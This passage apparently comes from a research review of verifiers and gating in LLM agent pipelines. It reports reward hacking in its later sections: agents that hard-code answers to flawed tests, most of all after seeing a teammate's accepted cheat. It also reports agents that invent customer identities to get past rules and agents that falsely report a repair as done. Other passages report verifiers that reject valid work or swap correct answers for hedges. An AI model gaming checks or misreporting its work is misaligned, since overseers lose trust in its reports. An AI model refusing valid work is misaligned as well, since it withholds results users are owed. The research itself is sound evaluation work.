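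Later work has looked for ways to choose the number of attempts without a fixed rule. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates task difficulty and verifier errors from a small set of labelled examples, then chooses which models to use, how many drafts to request and how strict the verifier should be. In every setting, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight on new tasks, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. For the coding agent, SPLIT used no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

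A pipeline that does not need to abstain can also retry when a set of automatic checks fails and then keep the best attempt, as the agents in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) do. After calibration, the checks passed 13% to 53% of wrong attempts, depending on the type of task, and failed 23% to 26% of correct ones. Success still rose by 1.0 to 4.6 points. Since a was at least 0.74 and b at most 0.53, the checks met the basic condition that a exceed b. The drawback of this design is that the user gets an answer even when every attempt was wrong.

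### A verifier that edits

When a verifier may edit, let r be the share of wrong drafts it repairs and d the share of correct drafts it damages. After editing, the share correct is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r.

Editing therefore helps only if (1 − p)r is greater than pd, or

r/d > p/(1 − p).

When 90% of drafts are correct (p = 0.9), the verifier raises the share of correct results only if it repairs wrong drafts at more than nine times the rate at which it damages correct ones. If it repairs five of the 10 wrong drafts in a batch of 100, it breaks even when it damages five of the 90 correct ones, a damage rate of 5.6%.

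*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that the necessary ratio rises from 3 at p = 0.75 to 19 at p = 0.95. At p = 0.95, a verifier that damages more than one in 19 correct drafts lowers the share of correct results, even if it repairs every wrong draft.

In one of Reitich's experiments, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading another model's solutions. This differs slightly from a verifier's edit, but the effect on accuracy is calculated the same way. When Llama 3.2 read Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of its 419 correct ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 correct ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

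Solving the condition for p shows that editing lowers the share of correct results when the baseline is above r/(r + d). *AMTFV* (2026) tested a system that uses mathematical tools to check and correct answers. Across seven models, the system repaired 18.4% of wrong answers and damaged 2.8% of correct ones, so its break-even baseline is about 87%. If the rates stayed the same, the system would make the answers of a 95% accurate author worse overall.

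If the verifier edits every draft repeatedly at fixed rates, accuracy moves towards the same fraction, r/(r + d), from above or below, so more rounds cannot make up for a poor ratio of repairs to damage. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) likewise describes accuracy approaching a limit over rounds of self-correction.

However, r may fall as authors improve, because the errors a strong model still makes tend to be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models (94%) repaired only 16.7% of its own errors, while the weaker two repaired 26.8% and 29.1%. With that accuracy and repair rate, the strongest model would have to damage fewer than about 1.1% of its correct answers for self-correction to raise its accuracy.

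A safer design lets the verifier edit only the drafts it would otherwise reject. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give a formula for this case. In the notation used here, if r and d now refer only to rejected drafts, the change in the share correct is

(1 − p)(1 − b)r − p(1 − a)d.

With p = 0.9, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the verifier rejects nine wrong drafts and nine correct ones out of every 100. It then needs to repair wrong drafts only slightly more often than it damages correct ones, instead of nine times as often. With b = 0.6, it rejects only four of the ten wrong drafts, so it must repair wrong drafts more than 2.25 times as often as it damages correct ones.

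*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives one reason why errors that a verifier finds can go uncorrected. If a model never learned an obscure fact, telling it that its answer is wrong barely helps unless the verifier also supplies the correct value, as the revenue verifier can.

Some apparent repairs only make an answer readable. If a model's first reply is cut off or badly formatted, a scoring program marks it wrong. A second reply with the same answer in the right format then looks like a correction. Chen, Qu and Wang measured the effects of format and answer changes separately in small and mid-sized models. In the 12 tests where unreadable answers were common, format changes affected the score more than answer changes did. Ordinary code can often repair the format, as in Kotte's camera experiment. When such repairs inflate r, it is a poor measure of whether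 the verifier can correct a wrong figure.

### When the assumptions fail

The retry formulas assume that drafts are independent and that a and b stay the same. In practice, an author often produces similar drafts for the same task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. Iyengar found that the real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems.

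Verdicts can repeat too. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same draft, submitting a wrong draft ten times is no more likely to get it accepted than submitting it once. The verifier will also keep refusing a correct draft that it has refused once. The table of mixed tasks would then overstate both the gains and the harm from retrying.

Feedback breaks independence in a different way. Suppose the reasons for a rejection help the author improve, so that p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 on the second attempt. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, about 97% of the answers released on that attempt are correct. But if the author only learns what the verifier tends to accept, and b rises to 0.4 while p stays at 0.6, the figure drops to 77%.

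Both a and b depend on the author as well as the verifier. With HumanEval's original tests as the verifier, Iyengar found that 1.5% of wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B passed, compared with 31% of wrong programs by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produce more false acceptances, because they measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, which also depends on p. Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and GPT-4o gets 90% right and Vicuna 10%. With Iyengar's rates, about 3% of GPT-4o's passing programs are then wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's. A developer who switches to a stronger author therefore has to measure the verifier's errors again.

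The edit rates depend just as much on the setup. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and the program, and 100 when it also saw material written by another model.

Averaging over different kinds of tasks can also make a verifier seem more discerning than it is. With the same mixture of easy and hard tasks, suppose the verifier accepts 90% of drafts on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, whether they are right or wrong. Over all drafts, a is 0.9 and b is about 0.23, and with one attempt the share correct rises from 40% to 72%. The verifier cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one on any task, and the share rises only because it leaves most of the hard tasks unanswered. With unlimited retries, the pipeline eventually answers every task, and the share correct falls back to 40%, the same as with no gate.

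## How does gated output compare with unchecked drafts in experiments?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent systems. Its classification, MAST, attributes 23.5% of the failures to verification problems. A check was wrong in 9.1% of failures and missing or incomplete in 8.2%, and the agents stopped too early in 6.2%. The remaining failures came from the design of the system or from agents working at cross-purposes.

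A gate would fix only some of these failures. It ensures that a check happens, which addresses the 8.2% caused by missing checks, but if the verifier is poor, those failures become incorrect checks, which already account for 9.1%.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline in which later agents committed to a confident probability without checking that earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. Having agents criticise one another did not reliably help. In another case, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

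Cemri and colleagues also tried fixes on ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. Adding a check against the task's overall objective raised ChatDev's success rate by 15.6%. Separately, giving one agent the final say raised it by 9.4%.

### Teams with and without a central checkpoint

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of organising a team of agents. It covered 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, with the same tools, prompts and limit on total steps. In "independent" teams, agents worked alone and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In "centralized" teams, an orchestrator divided the task, checked the agents' outputs and combined them.

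Kim and colleagues' best-known result is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. They estimated these figures from the tokens in each run's log, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused, so independent teams did not necessarily give 17 times as many wrong answers.

The amplification of wrong results, measured as a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Single agents completed 46.6% of tasks on average and independent teams 37.0%, so the independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often. In a regression that also included efficiency and other measures of coordination, the larger amplification figures had no significant effect on performance (p = 0.66).

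In a more direct comparison, using benchmark scores, centralized teams did better than independent ones on five of the six benchmarks, which is some evidence that a central checkpoint helps a team. But centralized teams clearly beat a single agent only in financial analysis, where the average score rose from 0.349 with a single agent to 0.631 with a centralized team. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, the score fell from 0.568 to 0.282, because the orchestrator split a short sequence of steps into parts that did not need separate agents.

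The experiment also cannot show how much the checking contributed. The orchestrator did other jobs besides checking, and centralized teams used almost four times as many tokens as a single agent, compared with 1.6 times for independent teams. In financial analysis, independent teams scored 57% higher than a single agent without any checking of their work, so much of the centralized teams' gain there probably came from dividing the work.

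### VReAct's pilot

Afoud and Wu changed fewer things at a time. They compared five versions of an agent in 47 runs on five questions that each take four linked lookups to answer. Each question came with 20 paragraphs of text, about four of them relevant. Every role in the agent used the same small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

The plain agent and a version with a planner each answered none of their ten questions. With a limit of 12 steps, they used all 12. Without the limit, they called the same tool repeatedly until the model's provider cut them off. The version with programmatic checks and no planner answered eight of ten correctly and abstained on the other two. It averaged 11.8 steps, so it did not succeed by working longer than the plain agent.

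The effective sample is even smaller because Afoud and Wu ran the model without randomness, and the successful version's second pass reproduced its first exactly. That version's eight correct answers therefore represent four of five distinct questions.

No version gave a wrong answer, so the pilot could not test whether the checks stop wrong answers. The checked agent finished its work or abstained with a reason, while the unchecked agent got stuck repeating itself endlessly. This difference may not be due to verification, because the checked versions also had three "guards", which control the agent's loop but do not judge correctness. One of them returned a stored result and a warning when the agent repeated an action. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this guard alone might have prevented the endless repetition, and they plan to test guards and checks separately.

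The checks themselves had some effect. They rejected 24 outputs, and in eight of those cases the agent then produced a different answer that passed. Afoud and Wu used model judges in only one version, where the judges rejected three outputs and prompted one such change.

Adding a planner to the checked agent cut its score from eight correct answers to one, partly because the agent had to divide its 12 steps among four subtasks. Three steps per subtask were just enough to search, read and answer, so the agent had no room to try a better search. Planning also let errors spread, as in a question that required the agent to identify the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born, the Italian who had explored its east coast for England, and that explorer's son (Sebastian Cabot, the correct answer).

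In the first subtask of its plan, the agent correctly identified the birthplace as Guadalajara, Mexico. The second was to find the navigator father of a person associated with that region, and the agent wrongly answered Giovanni Battista Caviglia. The third was to find who had explored the east coast of "the region in the result of subtask 2". That result was a person, but the agent answered James Cook anyway. It spent the rest of its budget on the last subtask without finding an answer.

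Every completed step passed its checks, because each result was the right type of answer to its own subtask and appeared in a paragraph the agent had retrieved. A check of how the steps fit together could have caught the mistake by comparing types, since the third subtask needed a region and received a person. VReAct's design includes such a check, but the pilot left it out. The pipeline abstained, so the user received no false answer, but two wrong intermediate results had still passed the step-level checks.

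Afoud and Wu also tried two larger models informally. These finished without help, but on harder questions they sometimes followed a plausible wrong lead to a fluent wrong answer. The model judge rejected some of these answers, and the programmatic checks missed all the ones it rejected. This suggests that the small model's results are a poor guide to the errors a gate would need to catch in a stronger model.

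### EULER's tests for false conclusions

EULER reached some wrong conclusions in Ren's experiments. After translating a conjecture into another field, it can prove something true there and still draw a false conclusion about the original conjecture.

Six tests are meant to prevent this. One checks the direction of the translation. If a conjecture implies a statement about graphs, disproving the statement disproves the conjecture, but proving the statement leaves the conjecture open. Three others check for added assumptions, failures in extreme cases, and information lost in translation. The last two check whether the new field offers a useful tool and whether the result would settle the original question.

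On the same 120 conjectures, EULER reached nine wrong conclusions without these tests and three with them. It resolved about as many correctly, 12 without the tests and 13 with them. It was wrong on seven conjectures only without the tests, on one only with them, and on two in both conditions. An exact statistical test gives p = 0.070, so the reduction is promising but could be due to chance.

These tests run before the resource-intensive part of the search, so they affect which ideas EULER pursues as well as which conclusions it accepts. To measure the filtering alone, Ren applied four acceptance rules to 26 results that were valid in the other field. Sixteen supported a correct conclusion about the original conjecture and ten did not.

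| Acceptance rule | Correct conclusions accepted | Wrong conclusions accepted | Share of accepted conclusions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid in the other field | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Also passes general tests | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Also passes tests tailored to the translation | 13 | 3 | 81% |
| Strict certification | 12 | 0 | 100% |

The tailored tests accepted 81% of correct conclusions and 30% of wrong ones. They blocked seven more wrong conclusions than the most lenient rule, but also three more correct ones, so they are worth using if a wrong conclusion does more than three-sevenths as much harm as a correct one does good. Their advantage over the general tests is less certain, because they accepted two fewer wrong conclusions but also two fewer correct ones. Ren allowed the same information and amount of expert time for both sets of tests.

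In the replay, stricter filtering always lost some correct conclusions. But in the live system, the tests reduced errors without lowering the number of correct conclusions, probably because rejecting a bad translation early leaves more of the budget for better ones.

Ren also ran the same six tests after the search instead of before it. Wrong conclusions rose from three to seven, correct ones fell from 13 to 11, and the median cost per conjecture rose from $568 to $621. Ren suggests that once EULER has an answer, it can more easily invent a link between that answer and the original question. A gate placed only at the end of a pipeline may have the same problem.

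### Can the author's own model verify its work?

A verifier that runs the same model as the drafting agent might repeat the agent's mistakes, as StateAct's finish gate often did. *VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a verifier could still improve results. An agent attempted each task ten times, and the verifier then examined all ten drafts. The tasks included reports, spreadsheets and code. The verifier could open the source files and run calculations, but it had no access to the correct answers or grading criteria.

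VeriHarness checks drafts with two model calls. The "disagreement resolver" examines claims on which the drafts differ, and the "consensus challenger" looks for evidence against claims that all the drafts share. A third call reviews their findings, picks the best draft and can revise it.

In one illustration, two drafts take a company's fiscal 2025 revenue from a preliminary report and give 100 million dollars. A third uses the final report and gives 120 million dollars. The resolver finds that the final report replaced the preliminary one, so 120 million is the right amount. The challenger then finds that all three drafts should have given the figure in euros. Choosing the best draft would give the right amount, but correcting the currency requires an edit.

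The table shows the average scores over five benchmarks.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One draft, unchecked | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten drafts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Ordinary verifier with access to files, picks a draft | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, picks a draft | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| New version written from the ten drafts, without checking the files | 49.9 | 52.3 |
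| VeriHarness, picks a draft and revises it | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Extra drafts alone explain little of the improvement, since a majority vote over the same ten drafts added less than one point. Giving an ordinary verifier access to the files produced about half the gain that VeriHarness achieved by picking a draft. Writing a new version without checking the files did worse than using VeriHarness to pick an existing draft. In these tasks, access to the files therefore helped more than being able to rewrite the drafts.

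The vote did poorly because agreement was a weak sign of correctness. Zhang and colleagues examined Opus's drafts on a benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks. When all ten drafts gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the drafts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues give several reasons why the same model can catch errors it made as an author. Different drafts expose alternatives that would be missing from a single attempt. The verifier can focus on one claim instead of completing the whole task, and it can look up evidence for that claim in the files. It also receives written instructions, called "skills", on how each kind of work tends to go wrong. For example, one instruction is to check that the formula for a growth rate uses the years named in its label.

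The skills account for about a third of the total gain. Without them, the score with revision fell by 2.1 points for Gemini and 2.3 for Opus. Human experts wrote the skills used in the main experiment, so the verifier had help from outside the model. In another experiment, Opus wrote its own skills using graders' marks on earlier failures, and these worked better than the human ones on new tasks. But this also required outside feedback, though the verifier received no grades for the new tasks.

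Errors shared across drafts remained the main weakness. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, picking a draft added 6.1 points when Opus's drafts disagreed and only 0.6 when they all gave the same answer. In about 70% of the shared errors the challenger missed, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the error came in a later step.

The verifier also left many better drafts unused. If it had always picked the highest-scoring draft, the average would have been about 63 for both models, so it achieved less than a third of the possible gain. VeriHarness records unresolved questions but still delivers results that might be wrong. Its scores therefore measure the quality of everything it delivers, not how well a fail-closed gate would work.

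### The cost of blocking unsafe steps

A check on the final result can come too late, for example after an agent has cancelled the wrong customer's flight. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) therefore placed a verifier before each action. Their agents handled simulated requests from airline and retail customers and had to follow rules such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking.

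The experiment included 2,970 conversations with two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest version, the agent acted without a check. The second version added a planner and a verifier that could reject an action and explain why. The third also gave the verifier the company's rules. The table compares the unchecked agent with the third version.

| Model and task | Tasks completed, unchecked → verified | Completed without breaking a rule, unchecked → verified | Tokens used, verified / unchecked |
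|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 |

Verification had little effect on the number of completed tasks. The largest drop was 3.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. Runs with verification used two to three times as many tokens. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose noticeably only for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, but stayed below 5%.

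Most violations involved made-up information. In one retail conversation with the unchecked agent, a customer did not want to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postal code 12345, and the simulated shop accepted this as identification. The agent completed the task, so a benchmark that checked only the final state of the order would have scored it as a full success.

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules. They conclude that verifiers can recognise violations but agents struggle to find an acceptable alternative, which explains only part of the result. With the rule-aware verifier, GPT-OSS-20B completed about 72 of its 345 retail conversations while breaking a rule, so the verifier apparently let many violations through. Model judges are poorly suited to spotting invented identifiers because they have to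 track where each one came from. Sah and colleagues propose, but did not test, a programmatic check that accepts an identifier only if it already appears in the conversation's records.

Rejections alone did not seem to make many tasks fail. Agents completed 21.3% of conversations with no rejections or technical errors, 18.7% of those with only rejections, and 7.7% of those with both. Harder tasks may have produced more rejections and errors, so these differences do not show how much the rejections contributed.

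### Who could release the result

The experiments differ in how much authority they gave the verifier, and most changed several other things at the same time.

| Experiment | What changed besides the presence of a check | Who could release the result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Division of work, communication and token use | The orchestrator combined the agents' work |
| Afoud and Wu | Loop controls and feedback for another attempt | The controller, only after the author's answer passed every check |
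| Ren | The choice of ideas to pursue, except in the replay of 26 results | EULER's central updater, using the checkers' records |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten drafts, extra computing and, in one version, revision | The verifier, which alone could write to the output folder |
| Sah and colleagues | A planner and feedback for another attempt | The verifier could block an action, but after three refusals the last proposal went ahead |

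None of these studies separates the effect of exclusive write authority from the effect of the check itself. A clean test would run two pipelines with the same drafts, verifier, evidence and computing budget. In one, the author could publish despite a rejection, and in the other, only the verifier could release the result. Any difference between them would come only from cases where the author overruled the verifier. Whether exclusive authority helped or did harm would depend on whether the verifier was usually right in those cases.

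Sah and colleagues approximated a gate that an agent cannot get past by persisting. In their original runs, when the verifier refused three proposals in a row, the last one went through anyway. They reanalyzed the recorded conversations and counted those tasks as failed instead. Only 28 conversations had reached the limit, and 27 of them had already failed, so the stricter rule changed the outcome of one task. This result is weak evidence about pipelines in which agents often ignore the verifier, and it concerns individual actions rather than final results.

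Cemri and colleagues' change to ChatDev also concerned authority, but having the final say in a team is different from being the only component that can write to the final store. VeriHarness reports results for a verifier that picks a draft and for one that also edits it. Editing added about two points but cost about three times as much as picking a draft. Because the verifier controlled the output in both versions, the comparison shows the benefit of letting this verifier edit and use more computing, but not whether taking release permission away from the author improves results.

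## What happens when the verifier judges by a weak rule?

When only the verifier can release results, no later step corrects its mistakes. If the verifier accepts the 25% growth rate, the number goes into the final store marked as verified, and a planning agent that later needs it has little reason to open the annual report. If the verifier rejects a correct 15%, the author cannot override the decision and publish it, and the user may never learn that the pipeline had the answer.

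In the customer-service experiment by Zhang and colleagues, false reports of success still got through in 21% of retail cases with the verifier, compared with 58% without it. In a smaller airline test, the verifier passed 16 of 41 wrong outcomes and rejected 7 of 17 correct ones.

### Five weak rules and the wrong-year figure

Each rule in the table passes the 25% draft, and each can also refuse a correct answer.

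| Rule | Why the 25% draft passes | A correct answer the rule could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is plausible | 25% is ordinary growth for an expanding company | 140% growth in the year of a merger |
| The verifier agrees with the author | The verifier divides the same two figures and also gets 25% | 15%, if the verifier itself reads the wrong column |
| The answer has a citation | The draft cites the annual report | 15% without a citation |
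| The answer passes a narrow test | Both figures appear in the report and the division is right | 15%, if the test expects "0.15" |
| The agents have gathered enough evidence | They have two revenue figures and a source | 15%, if the rule demands a second source and none exists |

A plausibility rule catches only errors that look strange. If the research agent had copied a figure in thousands instead of millions, the growth rate would have been absurd and the verifier would probably have caught the error. Model judges are often too lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a test on mathematics problems in which a model judge had a false acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false rejection rate of 16.2%.

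Agreement between two results is good evidence only if their errors are independent. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) tested an agreement rule on search results deliberately corrupted at a known rate. For each query, a program drew two results independently and accepted one only if the two shared at least half of their distinct words. The rule accepted no corrupted results, but it rejected many good ones. At a corruption rate of 30%, both results should be clean about 49% of the time, and the rule accepted 527 of 1,043 (51%), so it apparently rejected a good result whenever the other was corrupted. The rule raised the Qwen model's scores by 0.5 to 5.9 points and lowered the Llama model's by 1.7 to 4.8.

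The perfect record against false acceptance depended on each result being corrupted separately, but agents can share a mistake. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes agent tools for research in economic theory, acknowledges that its own procedure would pass a flawed lemma if the proposing and verifying models made the same mistake about it. A claim that holds only for the one random seed used in a numerical check would also pass, because the test is too narrow. A verifier's failed attempts to break a claim do not prove that the claim is true.

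A citation shows where the author claims to have looked. The stricter rule in *Theoria* (2026), a system for checking informal reasoning, requires the cited justification to support the entire change from one step to the next. In the revenue draft, the verifier would have to check the step from "the report lists 368 million" to "368 million is the 2024 figure". The report supports the first statement, but its column heading contradicts the second.

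### Rules that refuse too much

A designer worried about false acceptance may choose a rule that rejects nearly everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check agents' work. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions, depending on which model wrote them, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. Most of these false rejections were explicit failing verdicts, not crashes or missing decisions.

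The problem was worst when the program had to check the state of a system, such as the contents of a database. On average, the programs accepted 28% of valid solutions to those tasks, compared with 79% when they checked an agent's tool calls. On state tasks, one model's programs rejected every deliberate attempt to fool them but accepted only 23% of valid work. A team that tested those programs only with bad drafts would not discover how much valid work they reject.

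Combining checks can make this worse. Suppose a pipeline requires all three of its judges to accept a draft and treats a crashed judge as a refusal. If each judge crashes independently on 10% of calls, the pipeline will refuse 27% of correct drafts even if the judges never misjudge one. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of agents searching for proofs of open problems, traces its verification failures to combining a unanimity rule with a fail-closed error path, each of which is a sensible precaution by itself.

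### Vestrum's record of checks

*Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete record of the checks tried, including those that failed. Vestrum is a program that improves the software around an existing agent. A language model reads the logs of failed tasks, finds where each error began and proposes a change at that point. Vestrum then runs the changes on development tasks and keeps them only if they meet preset criteria for improvement. Many of the proposals were checks, so these trials also tested where in a pipeline a check belongs.

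The table covers the main benchmarks. AMA-Bench consists of questions about an agent's past work, LoCoMo of questions about long conversations, and Terminal-Bench of software tasks. In UltraHorizon, an agent must discover hidden rules.

| Benchmark and check | When it acted | Result in development | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA-Bench: compare every answer with the raw files | Finished answer | Rewrote 82 of 120 answers, repaired 5, broke 9 | No |
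| AMA-Bench: rewrite answers using the draft's evidence | Finished answer | Correct answers fell from 17 to 15 of 48 | No |
| AMA-Bench: recheck only questions about counts and states | Finished answer | Changed 12 answers, repaired 6, broke 4 | No |
| AMA-Bench: compare each note with its source | Writing of the note | Repaired 17 of 18 notes examined | Yes |
| LoCoMo: audit every answer | Finished answer | Changed 22 answers, improved 2, worsened 6 | No |
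| LoCoMo: judge claims against retrieved passages | Merging of evidence | Best of three arrangements, 79.6% against 76.3–77.0% | Yes |
| UltraHorizon: require sufficient evidence | Commitment to a rule | Held back answers in every episode, score 26.7 against 36.7 | No |
| UltraHorizon: replay all logged observations | Commitment to a rule | Score 30.0 against 16.7, together with other changes | Yes |
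| Terminal-Bench: require a test script and a statement of what must stay true | Before the first edit | Nothing to refuse, because agents already wrote both | Yes |

The first auditor had access to the evidence and was clearly instructed that the raw record overrides the draft. It still broke more answers than it repaired. Only about 36 of the 120 answers were initially correct, so it had far more wrong answers to repair than correct ones to break, but it repaired about 6% of the wrong answers and broke a quarter of the correct ones. The development log records the conclusion that "always-verify second-guesses correct answers".

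For three of the six damaged answers on LoCoMo, the auditor replaced a correct answer with a hedge such as "This cannot be confirmed from ...". A wider audit of individual claims changed 17 answers, making three worse and improving none.

These numbers are small. If repairs and damage were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 would occur about 42% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 6 to 2 about 29%. Some evidence also favours the auditors. The AMA-Bench auditor that checked only counts and states, and kept the draft unless the record contradicted it, repaired more than it broke. Vestrum dropped it because a later design moved the check to the notes. On LoCoMo, a complete pipeline with both auditors scored 82.2%, compared with 80.3% for the one that Parashar and colleagues kept. They gave more weight to the question-by-question comparison because the complete pipelines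 also differed in other ways.

The sufficiency gate failed in the opposite direction from the revenue example because its rule for "enough evidence" was too strict. The gate counted how many distinct values the agent had observed, but its requirement was never met, and the agent's score fell by ten points. An early version of the observation check had a similar problem. Used alone, it let the agent commit to an answer in only two of six episodes, because the agent could not write a rule that the check would accept. When the agent also had tables of its observations, it committed in five. According to the log, verification can reject an answer but cannot identify the right one.

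The checks that survived acted early, mostly by comparing an intermediate result with recorded evidence. Switching them off in the final tests lowered the score from 70.8 to 64.1 on one part of UltraHorizon and from 75.1% to 73.2% on LoCoMo. Each drop was about half of Vestrum's improvement. VReAct's check on each step is of the same kind.

Acting early is not enough, however, since the sufficiency gate also acted before the answer was final. The LoCoMo comparison is imperfect because the winning arrangement both moved the check and split fewer questions into parts. The auditors edited answers, so their results are weaker evidence about verifiers that can only accept or reject.

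### Tests that pass wrong work

On Terminal-Bench, some of the rejected designs had agents write and grade their own tests. The agents tended to copy the formula from their code and use it as the expected result, so the tests would pass even if the formula was wrong.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how reliable an agent's own passing check is. They ran ten agents three times each on 89 command-line tasks. For each run, they identified the first complete solution, rebuilt the system as it was at that point and graded it with the benchmark's official tests. They could then compare the agent's first check of that solution with the official result.

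Agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of these runs. When a check exposed an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. But when the checks exposed no error, only 51.5% of the solutions were correct. The checks detected 61.4% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired about half of the detected ones.

So nearly half of the passes went to wrong solutions. Luo and colleagues did not measure narrowness separately, but their labelling rules indicate what went wrong. They counted a check as failed if it showed any visible sign of an error, even one the agent overlooked, and as passed if it only confirmed that a file existed. The passes for wrong solutions therefore came mainly from checks that did not test the faulty part or that expected the wrong result.

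One example is a script that waits for a database to start. The agent tried it with an address that included a port number and found that the script treated the address as the database's name. A syntax check alone would have passed the script.

Stronger models were not better at detecting their own errors. GPT-5.5 detected 50% of its wrong solutions, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B detected 70%. The solutions GPT-5.5 passed were still correct more often (64%, against 30% for Qwen3.5-9B) because far more of its first solutions were right. The errors that remain in a strong model's work may be harder to detect. These agents checked their own work, so a separate verifier might do better, but it would face the same difficulty if it ran the same narrow tests.

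### Repairs that only seem to work

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing a live computer system, a job where a narrow test is especially tempting. In one group of tasks, users of a chat application cannot send messages, and the agent has an hour to find the cause and fix it.

Two sets of programmatic checks then grade the repair. The outcome checks measure speed, errors and the share of requests that succeed while traffic continues. The safety checks restart the affected service or trigger the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. They also confirm that the agent changed only what the task allowed and left protected data intact. The table shows the results of 3,000 runs.

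| | Passed the safety check | Failed the safety check |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the outcome check | 1,139 | 990 |
| Failed the outcome check | 246 | 625 |

Of the 2,129 runs that passed the outcome check, 990 (47%) failed the safety check. A gate that checked only whether the service was working again would have released almost as many unacceptable repairs as acceptable ones. Some of the 990 may have left the service running well, because an agent could also fail the safety check by changing a setting without permission.

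The share varied widely between tasks. On one of the chat tasks, all 150 runs passed the outcome check and 135 of them failed the safety check. On a task about database timeouts, only two of 53 failed the safety check. A team that measured its outcome check only on the database task would have badly misjudged how reliable it was on the chat task.

A test can also be too short. Fu and colleagues built a version of one task in which an outside process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had solved the problem. Each time, it had tested a write to the database, which succeeded because the fault had not yet returned. The outcome check rejected all 11 runs. A verifier that repeated the agent's single test could have made the same mistake.

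### The verifier's rule becomes the task

When an agent works towards a test for a long time, its work comes to fit what the test measures. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment in which 16 agents wrote a compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions, without a person directing each step. When many tests were failing, each agent could pick one and work on it. Carlini warns that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

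Carlini worked mostly on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini had to add stricter checks on every change. The finished compiler passes 99% of most test suites and can build the Linux kernel. But it cannot build every project, and the code it produces is less efficient than what GCC, a standard compiler, produces with all optimizations turned off. Carlini cautions that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

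The same thing can happen in the revenue pipeline. If the verifier complains only about missing citations, the author will learn to add citations, and nothing will prompt it to reread the column headings. Some agents may also mislead a verifier on purpose, but a weak rule can fail even when they don't.

### How false acceptances spread

A wrong verdict can also influence agents that had no part in the original work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

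In most experiments, agents could see their teammates' code, labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. This rule is weak because it accepts cheating and rejects honest solutions.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Announcing the rule led agents to cheat even with no teammates' code to copy. They cheated in 30 of 68 runs when they knew that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and in 4 of 68 when they did not.

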